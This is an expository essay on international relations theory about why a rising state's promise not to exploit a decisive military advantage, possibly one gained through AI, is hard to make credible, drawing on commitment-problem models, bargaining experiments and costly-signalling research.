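# How a dominant state can credibly promise not to exploit a decisive military advantage

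## What would a promise of restraint have to prove?

A promise of restraint is a pledge by a militarily stronger state not to use its strength to destroy or subjugate a weaker one. Political scientists study such pledges as part of the wider question of how states can make commitments that others believe when no higher authority will enforce them. The question is hardest when the stronger state is about to become much stronger. Suppose a state expects that within a few years it will be able to disarm its rival or dictate terms to it, and promises to do neither. The rival can still attack, sabotage whatever will produce the advantage, or bargain while it has something to bargain with. Later it may have none of these choices, so it has to judge the promise before anyone can see whether the leading state keeps it.

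The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state able to survive a betrayal can trust others and ignore the first ambiguous sign of menace, while a state that a betrayal would destroy has reason to arm early and perhaps to strike early. One of his examples is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin of safety to live with a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. A rival that faces a truly overwhelming advantage is in the position the supporters described, because it would have no second chance to correct a mistake.

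### The terms of the problem

A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on a rival without suffering unacceptable retaliation. Exploitation means using that lead to destroy or subjugate the rival, or to coerce it on matters of survival. Bullying a neighbour over fishing quotas is not exploitation in this sense. The rival's most drastic response is preventive war, a war begun now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

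The problem is much older than computers, but artificial intelligence has raised it in a new form. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it a decisive military advantage. They think it is unclear whether AI could ever provide such an advantage, but they worry that an adversary might go to war merely because it fears one.

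The promise is hard to believe because states live under anarchy, which Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, defines as the absence of any authority able to police agreements. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a court to make it pay damages, but states have nothing so dependable above them. Fearon argues that anarchy alone does not explain war. Because war harms both sides, two states should prefer some bargain to a fight, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but never make it because one will later have reason to break it. He treats preventive war as a commitment problem.

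An assurance is a promise not to harm another state, either unconditionally or on condition that it complies with some demand. Most assurances begin as cheap talk, meaning statements that don't change the speaker's later options or rewards. Cheap talk is nearly worthless here, because an aggressive state waiting for its advantage to arrive has every reason to sound restrained so that its rival won't act in the meantime. A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible.

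### Two different doubts

The rival can doubt the promise for two reasons, which are easily confused. It may not know what the leading state wants today, or it may know this and still doubt what that state will do once no one can stop it.

Doubt about what the leading state wants is a problem of information, because that state knows how much it would like to exploit a decisive advantage and its rival does not. Game theorists call the hidden characteristics that determine a player's behavior its type. In the simplest version, the leading state is one of two types, restrained or aggressive. A costly signal, meaning an act burdensome enough to deter some of the states that might otherwise take it, can help the rival tell the types apart.

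Doubt about future conduct is a problem of incentives, and better information may not resolve it. A simple game in Martin (2010), *International Institutions*, illustrates the difference. The game is about states joining bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but the same structure applies here. One state decides whether to cooperate with a second state, which may be reliable or unreliable. The second state then keeps its word or breaks it. A reliable state gains more from cooperation than an unreliable one does, but Martin assumes that without some penalty even the reliable state would gain more by cheating.

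Suppose breaking the promise is worth 10 to the leading state, whether it is reliable or not, while keeping it is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one.

- With no penalty, both types break the promise, since 10 is more than 6 and more than 2. The rival could read the leader's mind and be no safer.
- With a penalty of 5, breaking the promise is worth only 5. The reliable state keeps its word and the unreliable one does not, so the rival badly needs to know which it faces.
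- With a penalty of 9, breaking the promise is worth 1. Both types keep it, and the rival can stop worrying about character.

Information about type decides the matter only in the middle case. Signalling, which shows the rival what type of leader it faces, is therefore different from commitment, which changes what any leader would find worth doing. Martin notes that scholars often confused the two before Fearon's later work distinguished them. In practice, one act can do both. Patell and Guest point out that a signal that reveals good intentions often creates a reputation that the sender would lose by going back on it, which changes the sender's incentives too.

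Some evidence suggests that doubt about the other side's incentives can outlast doubt about what it wants. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, reports that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After several years of fighting, as in Sri Lanka, each side usually has a fair idea of the other's strength and resolve, so ignorance is unlikely to be what keeps them at war. Powell suspects that they cannot trust each other to honour a settlement. He acknowledges that this is a research bet based on limited evidence, and that uncertainty may matter a good deal when a conflict begins. This reservation is important for preventive war, where the question is whether a conflict begins at all. But he also shows formally that bargaining can fail without any uncertainty if power shifts fast enough.

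The leader who makes the promise may also not be the one who has to keep it. Leaders who sincerely favour the status quo, Jervis wrote, "cannot bind themselves and their successors" to it. Libya is an uncomfortable example. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, describes how the United States and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up his nuclear programme in 2003. Throughout the talks he suspected that they meant to disarm him and then attack anyway, and they took pains to convince him otherwise. Eight years later, American and British airpower helped topple him. The original assurance may still have been sincere. By 2011 Libya was in a civil war and both Western governments had changed hands, and Qaddafi could have predicted little of this in 2003 even if he had known their intentions perfectly.

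### How sure does the rival have to be?

None of this means that the rival needs certainty. In the middle case of Martin's game, where only the reliable type keeps its word, the rival should cooperate if

p > d / (b + d)

where p is the probability that the other state is reliable, b is what the rival gains if its trust turns out well, and d is what it loses if its trust turns out badly. When the loss equals the gain, p has to exceed one half. When the loss is 99 times the gain, p has to exceed 0.99, which looks hopeless for a promise about national survival.

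Martin's cautious state, however, gets zero if it refuses to cooperate, while a rival whose alternative is preventive war gets much less than zero. If the gain is still 1 and the loss 99, and fighting now would give the rival a payoff of −50, then trust is better than war whenever p exceeds 0.49. These figures are invented, but in general, the worse the rival expects the war to be, the less confidence it needs in the promise.

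Patell and Guest make a similar point without the algebra. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy others. Each doubt lowers the danger the adversary perceives, so a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep it from attacking. They do not extend this optimism to an adversary with none of these doubts.

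### The power to bind oneself

If the problem is that the leading state will be free to do as it likes, one remedy is for it to limit its own freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the ability to bind oneself can be a source of strength, because the power to constrain someone else may depend on it.

In his best illustration, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the house is worth more than that to the buyer, so he doesn't believe the buyer's claim that he will go no higher. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying slightly more would now gain him just under $4,000 on the house and lose him $5,000 on the bet. His claim has become true, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. The proof doesn't depend on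 his character, because anyone bound by that contract would have the same reason to refuse a higher price.

Schelling also pointed out that the seller could defeat this scheme by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Such a commitment is only as firm as the third party who holds the penalty, which is a problem when the state to be bound is strong enough to bribe or frighten most of the world.

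Promises require the same power to commit oneself as threats do. Corporations have a legal right to be sued, and nobody would lend to them without it. Where no court exists, the promiser has to find a substitute. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper a hold over him, either by confessing to something that would expose him to blackmail or by committing such an act on the spot.

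The rival of a rising state is in something like the kidnapper's position, though the comparison is morally unfair. It has leverage now, would give it up in return for safety, and will have none afterwards, so it needs to keep some hold over the rising state. Jervis saw why a dominant state finds this so hard to provide. A state that is secure because it is stronger than everyone else loses little when cooperation breaks down, so it leaves others "few hostages for its good behavior".

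The alternative to a hold is to remove the temptation altogether. In another of Schelling's examples, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to wreck its usefulness. This is foreclosure, which takes away the ability to exploit, whereas a penalty only makes exploitation less attractive.

A leading state needs to give this assurance for its own purposes, because its threats depend on it, even if it may feel that all this is too much to do for an adversary. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argues that the warning "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that he will not be shot if he stops. Otherwise he may as well keep coming. Schelling had seen this at home, when a vague threat of his anger was beginning to work on one of his children until another pointed out that Daddy was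 mad already. An enemy who expects an attack whatever he does also has more reason to strike first.

Some assurances become more credible the longer they are kept. A state that has not yet gained a decisive advantage cannot build much of a record this way, because its restraint while attacking is dangerous gives a rival little evidence of how it will behave once attacking is safe.

### Not to attack, not to coerce, not to entrench

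The promise "We will not exploit our advantage" contains several promises, and the value of each depends partly on whether anyone could tell if the leading state broke it. Schelling observed that people cannot always tell whether a promise has been kept. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the seller voted.

A promise not to attack is the easiest to monitor because invasions and missile strikes are hard to miss, although the victim of a sabotage campaign may struggle to show who was behind it. But if the advantage is decisive, the rival learns of the breach too late to do much about it. Visibility therefore helps only if someone else can punish the attacker or if the preparations can be seen in advance.

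Coercion can happen without any visible act. The leading state may deliver its threat in private, or the weaker state may give way before hearing one. Before the First World War, as Jervis recounts, Britain thought of its navy as protection for its shipping lanes, while Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could use it to threaten their colonies and trade. The fleet was an instrument of coercion whether or not the British meant it as one. If Germany had dropped a colonial claim because of the fleet, it would be hard to deny that Germany had been coerced, even though Britain could not easily be accused of breaking a promise. A pledge not to coerce therefore has to cover capabilities and deployments as well as diplomats' statements.

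Breaches of the promise not to entrench dominance are the hardest to identify. Entrenching dominance means making the lead permanent, for instance by denying others the technology they need to catch up or by building defences that cancel their deterrent. This need not harm the rival immediately, and almost every step towards it has an innocent explanation, since any prudent government tries to stay ahead. Patell and Guest note that adversaries who expect to catch up need an assurance that lasts only until they do. If the leading state makes its lead permanent, a promise that needed to last ten years must instead last for ever, and future leaders will have to keep it.

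When nobody can observe whether a promise is kept, Schelling advises basing the bargain on something people can observe. An employer who cannot measure a salesman's effort, for example, pays him by his sales. Similarly, a leading state might accept a ceiling on a particular weapon or a ban on a particular deployment, and leave its intentions out of the agreement. Its rival could then check compliance, but the leading state might respect the limit and still find another way to dominate.

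## Why does a coming shift in power undermine the promise?

Two states can understand each other perfectly, prefer peace, and still go to war because one of them is about to become much stronger. Fearon reasons that because war is wasteful, two states that can roughly foresee how a war would end could immediately divide the prize to match that outcome, and each would keep part of what the fighting would have destroyed.

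For the deal to last, the leading state must promise its rival a share of the benefits in every future year. But once the leading state has grown stronger, it can get more by threatening force, and nobody can hold it to the old share. The rival foresees this, so it compares what it could win by fighting today with the best terms it can expect from a much stronger neighbour, and it attacks if fighting looks better.

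### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Each values a benefit next period at 0.9 times its value today, so all the benefits from today onward are worth 10 in total. War reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. Today each side would win with probability 0.5, so war now gives each an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

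Next period the leading state's chance of winning rises to 0.9 and stays there. In Fearon's model the leading state makes the demands, and the rival either gives in or fights. A rival that fought after the shift could expect only 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it would give in to any demand, and the leading state would take the whole benefit in every later period. The most the leading state can do to make up for this is to hand over all of today's benefit, which is worth 1. Peace therefore gives the rival at most

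1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

which is far less than the 4 it expects from war. It fights.

| Outcome | Rival gets | Leading state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 4 | 4 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 1 | 9 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 45% to the rival | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Both states would be better off with the binding promise than with war, as they would with any binding deal that gave the rival between 40 and 60 per cent. The leading state would gladly sign such a deal today, but it cannot make the rival believe it would keep the deal, because next period it would rather have everything.

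A rise to 0.9 is much more than this argument needs. In Fearon's model the rival fights whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the leading state's chances of winning now and next period, δ is the weight on the next period (0.9 here) and c is the rival's cost of war. With the numbers above, war follows once p₂ exceeds about 0.567. An increase of less than seven percentage points is enough.

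That figure is low partly because Fearon lets the leading state dictate terms and keep everything that peace saves. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several apparently different routes to war back to large, rapid shifts in power, but its version of the argument makes the promise easier to believe. Powell considers the most that the leading state could credibly concede. That state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, which next period is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. It could therefore concede up to 2, making peace worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the rival. The rival still fights, because it can get 4 by fighting now, but the threshold rises from 0.567 to about 0.767. Between those two values, peace depends on how the states will divide what they save by not fighting.

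Powell's general condition is that bargaining must fail when the shift in what one side can secure by force is larger than the surplus that peace creates. In the example, the leading state could secure 4 by fighting now or 8 by fighting next period, worth 7.2 today. The shift is therefore 3.2, which is larger than the surplus of 2 that war would destroy.

A decisive advantage removes the reassurance in Powell's version. If the leading state is sure to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it can take nearly all 10 units by force, so the amount it can credibly concede shrinks towards zero. That leaves the rival with only the single unit it can get today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence.

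### Slow shifts can do it too

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so a gradual rise in power can undermine the promise without meeting the condition. Suppose the leading state's chance of winning climbs from 0.5 to 0.65, then to 0.8, then to 0.93, with everything else as before. No single step is large enough to meet the condition, but by the fourth period the leading state could secure 8.3 by fighting, so it could credibly concede only 1.7 from then on.

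Suppose the dominant state gives the rival the entire benefit until power shifts. The rival collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the later concession adds 0.729 × 1.7, or about 1.24. The total is 3.95, just under the 4 it would get from war today, so the rival does better by attacking at the start, before power has shifted. A more patient rival has even more reason to attack, because it gives more weight to the later periods in which it will be weak.

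### The rival fears the peace

Fearon thinks a declining state usually attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. He gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. The United States worried that if Iraq went on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, controlling so much oil would give it enormous bargaining leverage. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States next.

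If he is right, the rival wants to know what terms it will live under. A promise not to attack doesn't settle that, because the leading state can impose harsh terms without attacking.

Germany's position in 1914 shows how hard it is for a rising state to make a credible promise of restraint. The growth of Russian military power worried German leaders. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders feared that this would break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. In principle, Russia could have promised to hold back in return for being left alone, but Fearon considers such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have drifted into one whatever its original aims.

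He doesn't claim that this logic caused the First World War by itself. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war.

In Fearon's model, the worst peace is worth zero to the rival, because the rival can lose only what the two states are dividing. A rival that expects to be destroyed or subjugated would value that peace well below zero, so it would fight at worse odds than the example suggests.

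Better information about the leading state would not necessarily help. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure for years how far Hitler's ambitions went. Britain became less uncertain after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and war came closer. A few days before the war began, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him. Both governments were still somewhat uncertain, but Powell argues that they would probably have fought even without that uncertainty.

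The rival also has a commitment problem. Fearon argues that if it could commit now to fight next period over any unfair demand, its bargaining power would not collapse and it would have no need to attack today. In the example, after a rise to 0.9, the leading state would concede up to 2 rather than fight, so the rival could get at most 2 by holding out. That brings its total to Powell's figure of 2.8, which is still too little to stop it from attacking today. A commitment to fight can keep the peace after a moderate shift in power, but it is almost useless against a decisive advantage, and the leading state would have good reason to doubt it anyway.

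Another familiar remedy is repeated interaction, which gives people a reason to behave because they will have to deal with each other again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than have a gunfight. There is no sheriff to enforce a truce, and however long they might have lived as neighbours, the prospect of retaliation cannot deter a shot that leaves nobody to retaliate. Powell shows that this is also a problem of shifting power, because a state that declines to strike first gives the other side the chance to do so.

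Wars caused purely by the advantage of striking first are probably rare, because that advantage must exceed the combined costs of war. Fearon finds no leaders who reasoned this way, even in 1914. After all, those leaders had been at peace with the same weapons until that July.

### Why doesn't the leading state limit its own rise?

The argument so far assumes that states bargain over benefits but have no control over how power shifts. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, finds this implausible because states often bargain over power itself, agreeing to limit fleets, pull troops back from borders or abandon weapons programmes. If a large shift would provoke a war that the leading state doesn't want, that state should offer to become less powerful than it could be.

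In his model, two states bargain over both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. When they can trade those resources freely, they never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. In the worked example, rising to 0.9 leads to a war worth 4 to the leading state. It does better by stopping at 0.56, because it can then satisfy the rival with a share worth 4 and keep 6 for itself.

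Chadefaux gives examples of governments that seem to have understood this. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, the French foreign minister, limited the rebuilding of the French navy to two-thirds of the size of the British fleet, so as not to frighten Britain into a preventive attack. A few years later Catherine II of Russia won a string of victories over Turkey that alarmed Austria and Prussia. The powers restored the balance by taking territory from Poland, which gave Austria land to match Russia's gains. Fearon had already interpreted the diplomatic practice of "compensation" in this way.

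The remedy has several weaknesses, most of which Chadefaux discusses himself.

- Some sources of power cannot change hands. A state cannot give away its officers' experience or its scientists' knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to, because such things count mainly in combination with material forces, and a state with excellent officers can offset them by keeping fewer ships.
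- Power sometimes comes in lumps. A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't. A concession may then be too small to reassure the rival, or so large that the leading state becomes the one in need of a promise.
- Wealth and power overlap. China, he suggests, might be unwilling to slow its economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.
- The two sides may not be equally patient. A leading state that cares little about the future won't make large sacrifices now, even if a patient rival would accept nothing less. Chadefaux suspects that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, but he concedes that nobody can observe how patient a government is.

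Sudden shifts in power can also explain why appeasement fails. Powell reports an unpublished result of Fearon's about states that bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small transfer changes the military balance only slightly, the states never fight, and one gives ground step by step. If a particular ridge or river crossing would change the balance sharply, they may fight over it. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939. Stalin seems to have thought a few tiny Finnish islands were necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, largely because the Finns believed he would use the improved position to demand more.

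Chadefaux's argument works best for things like battleships, which a navy can count and scrap. A lead that rests on knowledge is much harder to reduce. Under his reply about officers and ships, the leading state would have to give up enough ordinary hardware to offset its knowledge, which might mean most of its hardware if the advantage is decisive.

### Shifts that a state chooses and hides

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) also doubt that shifts in power simply happen. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher summarises their argument that shifts fast enough to threaten peace almost always come from a government's decision to build new weapons. Uneven economic growth is usually too slow and too mild. The Japanese and German economies gained on the American one in the 1980s, but the United States never treated either country as a threat to its security because neither tried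 to build a powerful military or nuclear weapons. Iran has not been gaining economically on the United States, yet a nuclear weapon would transform the relationship.

Weapons programmes take years to pay off. If a stronger state can see a programme, it can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready, and a government that expects a strike won't start one. Power then doesn't shift, and the stronger state has no reason to fight a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that such wars require uncertainty about whether a programme exists. A government that means to upset the balance of power will hide its programme, and a government without one may be unable to prove that it has none. Kocher reports that they treat the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of the second problem, since the weapons programme that the Bush administration feared did not exist.

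The political scientist David Lake, quoted in a comment on Kocher's article, objected that there was little uncertainty about Iraq by then, because almost everybody believed it was developing such weapons and nobody inside the administration doubted it. That is a fair point about what officials felt, but they were wrong, and they could be certain only because they could not see what Iraq was doing, which is close to what Debs and Monteiro had in mind.

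A greater limitation for a promise of restraint is that their argument assumes a strong state is watching a weaker one. The United States could plausibly threaten to bomb an Iraqi or Iranian programme. A weaker rival may see every laboratory and shipyard in the leading state and still have no threat that would stop the work. Openness would then keep the rival from attacking over an imaginary danger, but if the danger is real, the rival would learn only how long it has before the danger arrives.

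### The problem in the laboratory

Wars are too few and too complex to test these arguments cleanly, so researchers have run experiments with volunteers. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students at Nanjing Audit University in China play a two-stage bargaining game. At each stage, a "rising" player offers a "declining" player part of a pie worth 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. Fighting costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player's probability of winning a fight falls from 0.8 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second.

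Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can give at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second. If players reason as the states in Fearon's model do, every game ends in immediate war.

The researchers then varied the game, one feature at a time. In all, 470 students took part, each playing 20 rounds.

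| Version of the game | Value of fighting at once | Does theory predict war? | Games with immediate war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | Yes | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (0.7 to 0.3) | 9 | No | 41.0% |
| Binding promise about stage two | 11 | No | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of free chat | 11 | Yes | 28.9% |
| Same opponent in every round | 11 | Yes | 37.4% |
| War costs 9 | 7 | No | 26.8% |
| War costs 1 | 15 | Yes | 71.8% |

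The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effects wherever the researchers changed the shift in power, the cost of war or the ability to commit. It is badly wrong about their size, since war was common where the theory predicted none and far from universal where it predicted certain war.

In the baseline, rising players also announced what they planned to offer in stage two, but they were not bound by it. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. Declining players were right to ignore them, because in games that reached stage two, the rising player offered an average of less than half a token out of ten.

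Binding promises helped less than one would hope, partly because the rising players often promised too little. In 42.2% of games they promised less than the 11 tokens that the other side could expect from war, and about 60% of those games ended in immediate war, compared with about 32% of games in which they promised at least 11. In theory, the rising players should gain from being able to bind themselves, but they earned 3.6 tokens on average, against 3.7 in the baseline, while the declining players' average rose from 10.2 to 11.8. This result counts against the hope that leading states will bind themselves out of self-interest.

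Free conversation led to less war than an enforceable promise did, although it should have had no effect. Many pairs used it to agree on an even split, with the declining player getting either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The second arrangement requires the declining player to trust the rising player to hand over the other 5 tokens later. Declining players who had been able to chat refused a first offer of 5 only 31.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% in the baseline. Abbink and colleagues don't think chat worked by making declining players trust the rising player's announced plan, because the announcements made little difference in this version either. The effect of chat may have more to do with a shared sense of what is fair.

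This offers little comfort, because a rival that misjudges a decisive advantage may not get another chance. The students earned about ten dollars each, and one whose trust was misplaced lost some tokens and played another round.

Playing the same opponent repeatedly reduced war in Nanjing, but a long future can also have the opposite effect. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) studied a game in which two players divide resources while their bargaining strength changes. A higher chance of further play usually makes cooperation easier, but in his model it makes the commitment problem worse, and Abbink and colleagues report that his experiment supported this. The two findings are compatible. In Nanjing the whole contest restarted each round, so a declining player could punish an opponent for being greedy in the previous round. In Tingley's game, a longer future means that the declining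 player spends more time in the weaker position.

### If the logic is right, where are the wars?

States rise and decline constantly, and great powers seldom attack each other simply to stop it. This looks like strong evidence against the theory.

Scholars disagree about how often shifts in power lead to war. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Graham Allison, whose count Abbink and colleagues cite, found 16 modern cases of a rising power challenging a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. But a war that follows a shift in power need not have been fought to prevent it, and Allison's count leaves out rising powers that nobody saw as challengers. Fearon also cites Jack Levy's view that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves.

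Chadefaux answers a closely related objection, that states almost never fight pre-emptive wars (wars launched against an attack that seems imminent). He argues that states foresee the danger and either negotiate it away or never build the forces that would create it. The same could be true of preventive wars, and Choiseul's navy is the kind of evidence that would support this. Without such evidence, the reply is too convenient, because peace would count as support for the theory just as war does.

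The cost of war offers a simpler explanation. In the worked example, the rival gets 1 from peace even if the leading state takes everything from next period on. If war cost the rival more than 4, fighting now would be worth less than 1, and no shift in power could make it attack. Consistent with this, only 7.8% of declining players in the experiment fought when war cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered everything it could in the first stage. War between great powers with nuclear weapons may well be costly enough to deter attack in the same way. The cost of war deters the rival less if it expects the coming peace to be worse than losing everything the two states now divide.

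In 1953, after the American atomic monopoly had ended without an attack on the Soviet Union, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, about what would happen once Moscow had a large nuclear force. As Powell reads the letter, Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship at home. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. Powell treats this as a separate commitment problem, in which a state attacks because guarding the peace for ever would cost more than trying to end the threat. This gives a leading state a motive to break a promise of restraint, even towards a rival that has done nothing to provoke it.

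## What makes a signal of restraint believable?

In the Nanjing experiment, declining players rightly ignored announcements that a greedy player could make as easily as a fair one. A costly signal works best when only one type of sender is willing to send it.

Suppose a state threatens to fight for a disputed province, and its challenger will back down if it finds the threat believable. A resolved state values the province at 8, and an irresolute one values it at 3. If the state must spend 5 on mobilising troops to be believed, a resolved state still gains 3, while an irresolute one would lose 2 and so doesn't mobilise. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the types behave differently and so reveal which type they are. If mobilising cost 2, both types would do it, and if it cost 9, neither would. When every type does the same thing, the outcome is a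 pooling equilibrium, and the challenger learns nothing about the state's resolve.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders sink costs when they spend money upfront on something like a mobilisation and cannot recover it, whatever happens next. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word, usually by committing themselves in front of voters who would punish a retreat, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. In Martin's terms, sinking costs is a way of signalling and tying hands is a way of making a commitment.

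Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. If they send one, they respond when challenged. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who mobilises has spent the money even if the challenger backs off, whereas a leader who makes a public commitment is penalised only if he abandons it. But that penalty may then force him to fight. Fearon admits that the result on bluffing is puzzling, since the reasoning that rules out bluffs in the model doesn't seem to apply in every real crisis.

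Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops is the standard example of a sunk cost, but it also improves a state's chance of winning and so can make it more willing to fight. In his model, each side chooses how far to mobilise, and the odds of victory depend on both choices. Bluffing then becomes possible again, and keeping the peace may take larger forces than fighting a war would.

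### From resolve to restraint

Fearon and Slantchev both ask how a state can prove that it will fight. American policy gave scholars a good reason to study this, because after 1945 the United States had to make credible its threat to go to war for interests all over the world, as Reiter (2025) recounts in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands. A leading state that promises not to exploit its advantage must instead prove that it will hold back, and part of the logic does not apply to that case.

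The main difficulty is that an aggressive state may gain more from being believed than a restrained one. In the example of the province, the resolved state had more to gain, so it could outspend the other. Now suppose that a rival will leave the leading state alone if it believes the promise of restraint. A restrained state gets 6 if the rival believes it and 0 if not. An aggressive state gets 14 if the rival believes it, because it can later exploit the advantage it has built up in peace, and 5 if the rival resists from the start. Being believed is therefore worth 9 to the aggressive state and only 6 to the restrained one. If states tried to prove their good faith by burning money in public, the aggressive state could match any sum the restrained one was willing to burn, and only the aggressive state would be willing to burn as much as 8.

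A signal's expense alone is therefore not evidence of restraint. Sending the signal must hurt an aggressive state more than a restrained one, and the obvious way to ensure this is to give up something useful mainly for aggression. Suppose that scrapping an invasion fleet lowers either type's payoff by 3 and rules out later conquest. Either type then gets 6 − 3 = 3 if it scraps its fleet and is at peace with its rival. A restrained state prefers this to the 0 it would get by keeping the fleet, but an aggressive state would rather keep the fleet and get 5. These numbers are invented, and a restrained state might dread war so much that it valued being believed more than an aggressive state did. Expense alone could then distinguish the two types, but the rival cannot know whether this is the case.

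Slantchev's point about mobilisation also applies in reverse. The forces that prove a state's resolve would alarm a rival looking for proof of restraint. Disbanding them reveals something about the state's intentions and makes a later attack less likely to succeed, so the rival is somewhat safer even if it has misjudged those intentions.

Tying hands carries over more easily to promises of restraint, because a leader who doesn't mean to attack expects never to face the penalty for breaking the promise. Fearon found that tying hands with a public threat can push a leader into a war he would rather avoid, but a public promise of restraint discourages him from going to war. However, a threat made in a crisis is usually tested within weeks, whereas a promise not to exploit a future advantage is tested years later, after power has shifted. The penalty then matters only if someone is still able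 and willing to impose it.

### Costs that come later and costs that come back

In Fearon's account, a state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterwards, and a tied-hands cost later, depending on what it does. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that this leaves unexamined two other combinations of when the cost falls and whether it depends on later behavior. His examples concern threats, but each kind of cost has a counterpart for promises of restraint.

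| | Falls on the state whatever it does | Depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost (destroying finished missiles) | Reducible cost (leaving a deposit that it gets back if it keeps the promise) |
| Paid later | Installment cost (paying for foreign inspectors every year) | Tied-hands cost (suffering sanctions if it attacks) |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must then keep paying to guard and maintain it. He puts the specialised infrastructure at $384 million in total and the upkeep of a single NATO nuclear base at roughly $260 million a year, so the later payments soon exceed the initial spending. They are also less reliable as evidence, because a government can stop making them. Unless stopping would leave the government worse off than continuing, its promise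 to keep paying also needs enforcing.

A reducible cost is one that the state has already incurred but can offset by doing what it said it would do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. This did little to help the United States win a war, but it reduced what the country would lose in one, which made its threat to fight easier to believe. Quek notes that just before Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to propose a settlement, he received intelligence that included an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties.

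To compare the four kinds, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Respondents read that Country X threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
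|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

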